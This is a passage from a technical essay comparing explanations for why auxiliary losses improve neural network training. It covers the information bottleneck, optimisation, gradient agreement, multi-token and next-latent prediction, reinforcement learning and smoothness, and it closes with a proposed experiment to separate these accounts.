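With b = 10,000 and a = 100, this comes to 10,100 units for a single task, 5,100 for two tasks and 200 for a hundred. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, bounded the error instead. With n examples per task, the average excess error over the tasks is roughly at most

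√(C_encoder / (nT)) + √(C_head / n),

where each C measures how rich a set of functions training can choose from. Only the first term shrinks as tasks are added, because every task's examples help to choose the encoder but only its own examples help to choose its head.

Both results assume that one encoder suits all the tasks. They also bound only the average error across tasks, so the main task could get worse while the others improve. A single auxiliary task can at best halve the encoder's contribution to the bound, so the results support training on many tasks more strongly than adding one auxiliary loss.

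Suppose the input is a thousand random bits and the main label is whether the first two differ. Neither bit alone carries any information about the label, so the relevant pair is hard to find. An auxiliary label equal to the first bit identifies one member of the pair. A representation that serves both tasks holds two bits, one of them superfluous for the main label, so the IB objective scores it worse by β than a representation that holds only the main label. The sharing account predicts that the auxiliary task will help anyway. Including both labels in Y removes the conflict, but then the principle no longer explains why the second label was worth adding.

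### Easier optimisation

An extra loss may simply help training reach a good solution. If each of 20 layers shrinks the gradient by a fifth, about 1% of the gradient from the final loss reaches the first layer, compared with 33% of the gradient from a classifier attached after layer 5.

Scardapane and colleagues restate a theorem by Lee and colleagues about networks with auxiliary classifiers. If the extra losses together have curvature of at least c near the best weights, then after t training steps they reduce the expected squared distance from those weights by a factor of order tᶜ. For c = 0.25 and 10,000 steps, tᶜ is 10. The theorem assumes that the combined loss has the same optimum as the main one. In InfoPro, early classifiers led the network to discard information that later layers needed, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

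A short path for the gradient is not enough either. In the 16-part ResNet-32 of Ma and colleagues, every part received its whole training signal from a classifier attached directly to it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.1% when each classifier had at most one hidden layer and 93.5% when it could have up to five. The deeper classifiers lengthened the path and still did better. (Their losses replaced the final one in the early parts, whereas an ordinary auxiliary loss is added to it.)

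The cleanest case for optimisation is theoretical. Milanesio and colleagues study a "student" network with two outputs that learns from a "teacher" network of the same form. Every training step uses a fresh example with noisy labels. The teacher's hidden weights are right for both outputs, so the auxiliary output does not change the optimum. For a linear network and a small learning rate, the error on the main task is nevertheless

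ε = ε₀·[1 − ρ²·λ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)],

where ε₀ is the error without the auxiliary task, ρ is the correlation between the two sets of output weights, and λ is the auxiliary weight. The best λ is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, for any nonzero correlation. At that weight the error falls by 17% if the tasks coincide and by 4% if ρ = 0.5. At λ = 1 the gain has disappeared, and at λ = 2 the error for identical tasks is two thirds higher than with no auxiliary task.

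The auxiliary output provides a second noisy measurement of the same hidden weights, which averages out some of the label noise. It also enlarges each update, as a higher learning rate would, and the harm from this eventually outweighs the benefit of averaging. The IB objective predicts no benefit here, because the ideal representation is the same with and without the auxiliary task. Since the final error without the auxiliary task, ε₀, is proportional to the learning rate, lowering the rate by 17% would reduce it as much as the best possible auxiliary task. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the rate separately for each loss.

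### Gradient agreement

For one small step of size η on the combined loss, the main loss falls by approximately

η·(|g_main|² + λ·g_main·g_aux),

where g_main and g_aux are the gradients of the two losses. The second term is positive if the gradients point in similar directions. Take g_main = (1, 0) and λ = 1.

| g_aux | g_main·g_aux | Change in the main loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | falls by 1.6η |
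| (0, 1) | 0 | falls by η |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | falls by 0.4η |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | rises by 0.5η |

An auxiliary loss that conflicts with the main objective can seriously harm performance. In preliminary experiments, *Wiring Matters* (2026) gave a robot controller an auxiliary loss about affordances, the actions that objects make possible. The robot's ability to follow instructions collapsed when the gradient from this loss reached the main body of the network, and the paper then blocked that gradient.

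Removing conflict between gradients does not guarantee a benefit. *MAC* (2026), a benchmark for predicting whether advertising leads to a purchase, tests two remedies. One weights each auxiliary loss by how similar its gradient is to the main one. The other deletes the conflicting component, which would turn an auxiliary gradient of (−0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8) if the main gradient pointed along the positive first axis. Both helped weak models slightly and made strong ones slightly worse. Perfect agreement also does little by itself, since an exact copy of the main loss only makes the steps larger.

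### Predicting later tokens

The best evidence on gradients comes from language models with extra heads for later tokens. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, splits the gradient of such a head into two parts. Suppose the head gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. By the time the model has read up to that position, its ordinary next-token prediction is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The text turns out to contain the second token. The gradient on the head's scores is its prediction minus the actual token, and

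(0.5, −0.7, 0.2) = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) + (0.7, −0.8, 0.1).

The first vector on the right pulls the head towards the model's own later prediction. The second is the error of that later prediction. If the later prediction is accurate, this error is pure sampling noise and averages to zero over many texts.

In models of 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the residual made up about 80% of the auxiliary gradient that reached the shared layers, and its signal-to-noise ratio was less than a quarter of the useful part's. Teoh also found that moving the shared hidden state a small step along the useful part lowered the next-token loss, while moving it along the residual raised the loss. A method called Soft-MTP removes the residual from the gradient that trains the heads and the shared layers. The table compares models with 1.2 billion parameters.

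| Measure | Next token only | Standard extra heads | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy on eight benchmarks | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| School mathematics, after fine-tuning | 47.7% | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| Competition mathematics, after fine-tuning | 24.8% | 23.2% | 25.0% |
| Programming, best of 64 attempts | 39.0% | 40.9% | 43.9% |

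If next-token predictions are accurate, standard training and Soft-MTP have the same optimum, because the residual averages out. An objective that scores only the ideal representation therefore can't explain why Soft-MTP does better. The improvement must come from how training proceeds, which favours the optimisation and agreement accounts.

The experiment does not separate noise from conflict, since removing the residual removes both. Local agreement is also a poor predictor of final performance. A step along the useful part lowers the next-token loss, but the Soft-MTP model finishes training with higher perplexity on web text than the model trained without an auxiliary loss.

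### Predicting the next hidden state

A second result from language modelling supports the bottleneck explanation better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) trains a transformer so that a small extra network can predict its next hidden state from the current one and the next token. The paper proves that if this prediction and the next-token prediction are both perfect, the hidden state contains all the information that the earlier text provides about the later text. In IB terms, the hidden state is sufficient for Y, where Y is the rest of the text.

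The theorem does not imply that the hidden state is minimal, because a full copy of the past would also satisfy it. Teoh and colleagues therefore measured the compactness of hidden states in models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the hidden states vary. The third column shows how often a model produces the same continuation after two different routes that reach the same junction and have the same destination.

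| Training objective | Effective rank | Same continuation | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 160.1 | 65% | 85% |
| Several tokens, separate heads | 57.7 | 64% | 95% |
| Several tokens, predicted jointly | 215.8 | 32% | 87% |
| Next hidden state | 52.7 | 71% | 95% |

The new objective produced the most compact states and tied for the best score on detours, as we would expect if compression helps. But separate token heads did just as well on detours, even though they merged equivalent routes no more often than ordinary training did. Joint prediction had the highest effective rank and still slightly beat the ordinary model on detours. Effective rank also doesn't measure I(X;Z), because a single continuous direction can carry unlimited information.

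Teoh and colleagues attribute the gains from predicting future hidden states partly to a richer training signal, an explanation that doesn't require compression. A hidden state determines probabilities for the whole vocabulary, while a token is a single outcome. On the Countdown arithmetic task, predicting one hidden state ahead raised accuracy from 33.1% to 54.8%, while one extra token head reached 39.2%. With eight steps of prediction, the two methods were nearly equal, at 58.7% and 57.3%. The average over general language benchmarks rose only from 58.8% to 59.2% at best.

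### When rewards are rare

In reinforcement learning, auxiliary losses help most where the reward gives the agent too little to learn from. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, used 60 grid-world tasks that reward the agent only at the end, and only if it succeeds. They added a head trained on simulator labels to describe the agent's position, goal, last action and inventory. Agents with this head did better on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty and on 40% of the 15 hard ones. There was no difference on the easiest tasks, and neither kind of agent solved the hardest.

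The benefit depends on what the auxiliary head predicts. On one medium task, an agent that predicted only its goal and subgoal reached an average return of about 0.1, while one that predicted its position and the effect of its last action did well. If any additional gradient were enough, both sets of predictions should have helped.

Nasir and colleagues call the representation compressed because a probe needs a shorter code to read facts from it, such as whether the target is visible. Those facts are easier to find, but I(X;Z) may well have risen. They also treat a high effective rank as a sign of a good representation, whereas Teoh and colleagues prefer a low one. Neither preference is a reliable general rule, and Nasir and colleagues note that rank rises anyway when an agent learns to complete its task.

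*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) gives agents tasks in which they must track a hidden state. A loss for predicting that state added almost nothing when the agent had already learned to infer it from rewards, but helped more when the basic method failed. In one task, the agent also received an observation channel that hinted at the state, and was trained with a loss for predicting that channel. The reward was 0.93 with the loss and 0.90 with the channel alone, so most of the improvement came from the hints. The loss helped more when conditions differed from training, raising the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

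Losses that predict the future can also hurt performance. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that latent self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and conjectures that it preserves information when the reward is uninformative. *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023) tested, as a control, a loss that only pushes representations apart, and found that it did not provide the full benefit of prediction. That benefit disappeared as the environment became more random and there was less structure to learn.

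These results fit the sharing account, in which the auxiliary task supplies evidence about features that the main task also needs. They also fit the part of the IB objective that rewards keeping information about Y, if Y is the best action and the agent would otherwise lose track of facts that determine it. None of the experiments tested whether discarding information helps.

### Smoothness

The noise in VIB limits information, but it also has an effect that needs no information theory. Let a decoder f read z + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and let r = f(z) − y be its error without noise. For small σ,

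f(z + σε) ≈ f(z) + σ·∇f·ε + ½σ²·εᵀHε,

where ∇f is the slope of f and H its matrix of second derivatives. Subtracting y, squaring, averaging over the noise and keeping terms up to σ² gives

E[(f(z + σε) − y)²] ≈ r² + σ²·|∇f|² + σ²·r·tr(H).

Once the network fits its training data, r is close to zero and the last term disappears, leaving a penalty on the squared slope. At σ = 0.24, the penalty is 0.23 for a slope of 2 and 0.014 for a slope of 0.5. Bishop showed in 1995 that noise in the input penalises the whole network's sensitivity to its input. Noise in Z penalises only the decoder's sensitivity to Z.

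A network can avoid the second kind of penalty by making Z larger, unless the loss also penalises the size of Z. Smoothness and compression therefore explain equally well why the squared-size penalty of Kirsch and colleagues needed noise to work.

Smoothness and the IB objective can favour different representations. A representation that copies the entire input meets the smoothness criterion if the decoder's output changes gradually with its input, but the IB objective penalises every unnecessary bit. A one-bit representation that flips at the slightest change in the input can have an ideal IB score, even though it is as far from smooth as possible.

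Margin theory, a related explanation, overlaps more fully with the information bottleneck (IB) principle. Nikolaou, Reeve and Brown (2020), in *Margin Maximization as Lossless Maximal Compression*, consider classifiers whose output lies between −1 and 1. The margin is the output multiplied by the true label, so it is large for confident, correct answers. If every training example has the largest possible margin, the output equals the label and holds no other information. In their experiments with gradient boosting, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, test error was lowest on average once the model had reached this point. The same output is then optimal under both margin theory and IB, so such experiments can't distinguish between them. An encoder that memorises its training set also satisfies both.

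### A decisive experiment

To choose between these accounts, an experimenter has to vary one suspected cause and hold the others fixed, in a network whose information can be measured. The experiment could use computer-generated pictures labelled by shape, with eight equally common shapes and with position, colour and background irrelevant to the label. The encoder would output 12 binary units, giving 4,096 possible codes. It would be trained on 5,000 pictures, and another million would be used to measure how often each code occurs within each class, which is enough to estimate I(X;Z|Y) to within a few hundredths of a bit. If noise flips each unit 5% of the time, the experimenter subtracts the noise's known entropy of 3.4 bits.

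In the first half, all networks would hold 4 superfluous bits and classify the training pictures perfectly. For each setting, the experimenter would train with a range of compression weights and keep the networks that end within 0.2 bits of the target. It would be a mistake to match label information on new pictures as well, because that would nearly fix the test error that the experiment has to explain. Three things would vary:

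- Gradient agreement. Before each update, the program adjusts the combined gradient of all the extra losses so that its cosine with the main gradient is 0.5, 0 or −0.5, without changing its length.
- Noise. Each unit flips with a probability of 0, 2% or 5%.
- The auxiliary target. The network predicts the position, the background or a fixed random label for each picture.

Running 20 random seeds for each of the 27 combinations takes 540 matched networks. The second half would keep agreement, noise and target fixed and use the compression weight to vary superfluous information from 1 to 8 bits.

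| Source of the benefit | Test error at equal information | Test error as superfluous bits fall |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Same in every setting | Falls |
| Gradient agreement | Lower at a higher cosine | Little change |
| Smoothness | Lower with more noise | Little change |
| Shared features | Lower for targets that need the same features as the shape | Little change |
| Stability | Lower where the encoder varies least between training sets | Little change |

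The learning rate needs separate tuning in every setting, for the reason Milanesio and colleagues give. Retraining with some of the pictures replaced would show how much each encoder depends on its training set. The experimenter should also record how quickly the training loss falls, since a gain that disappears with longer training suggests that optimisation explains the benefit.

Matching also has a weakness, which is that the matched networks differ in penalty strength. A network that must predict the background needs a stronger penalty to get down to 4 bits than one with an easier target. The second half of the experiment does not select networks this way. If test error stays the same across the first half and falls as superfluous information falls in the second, selection is an unlikely explanation and compression is a good one.
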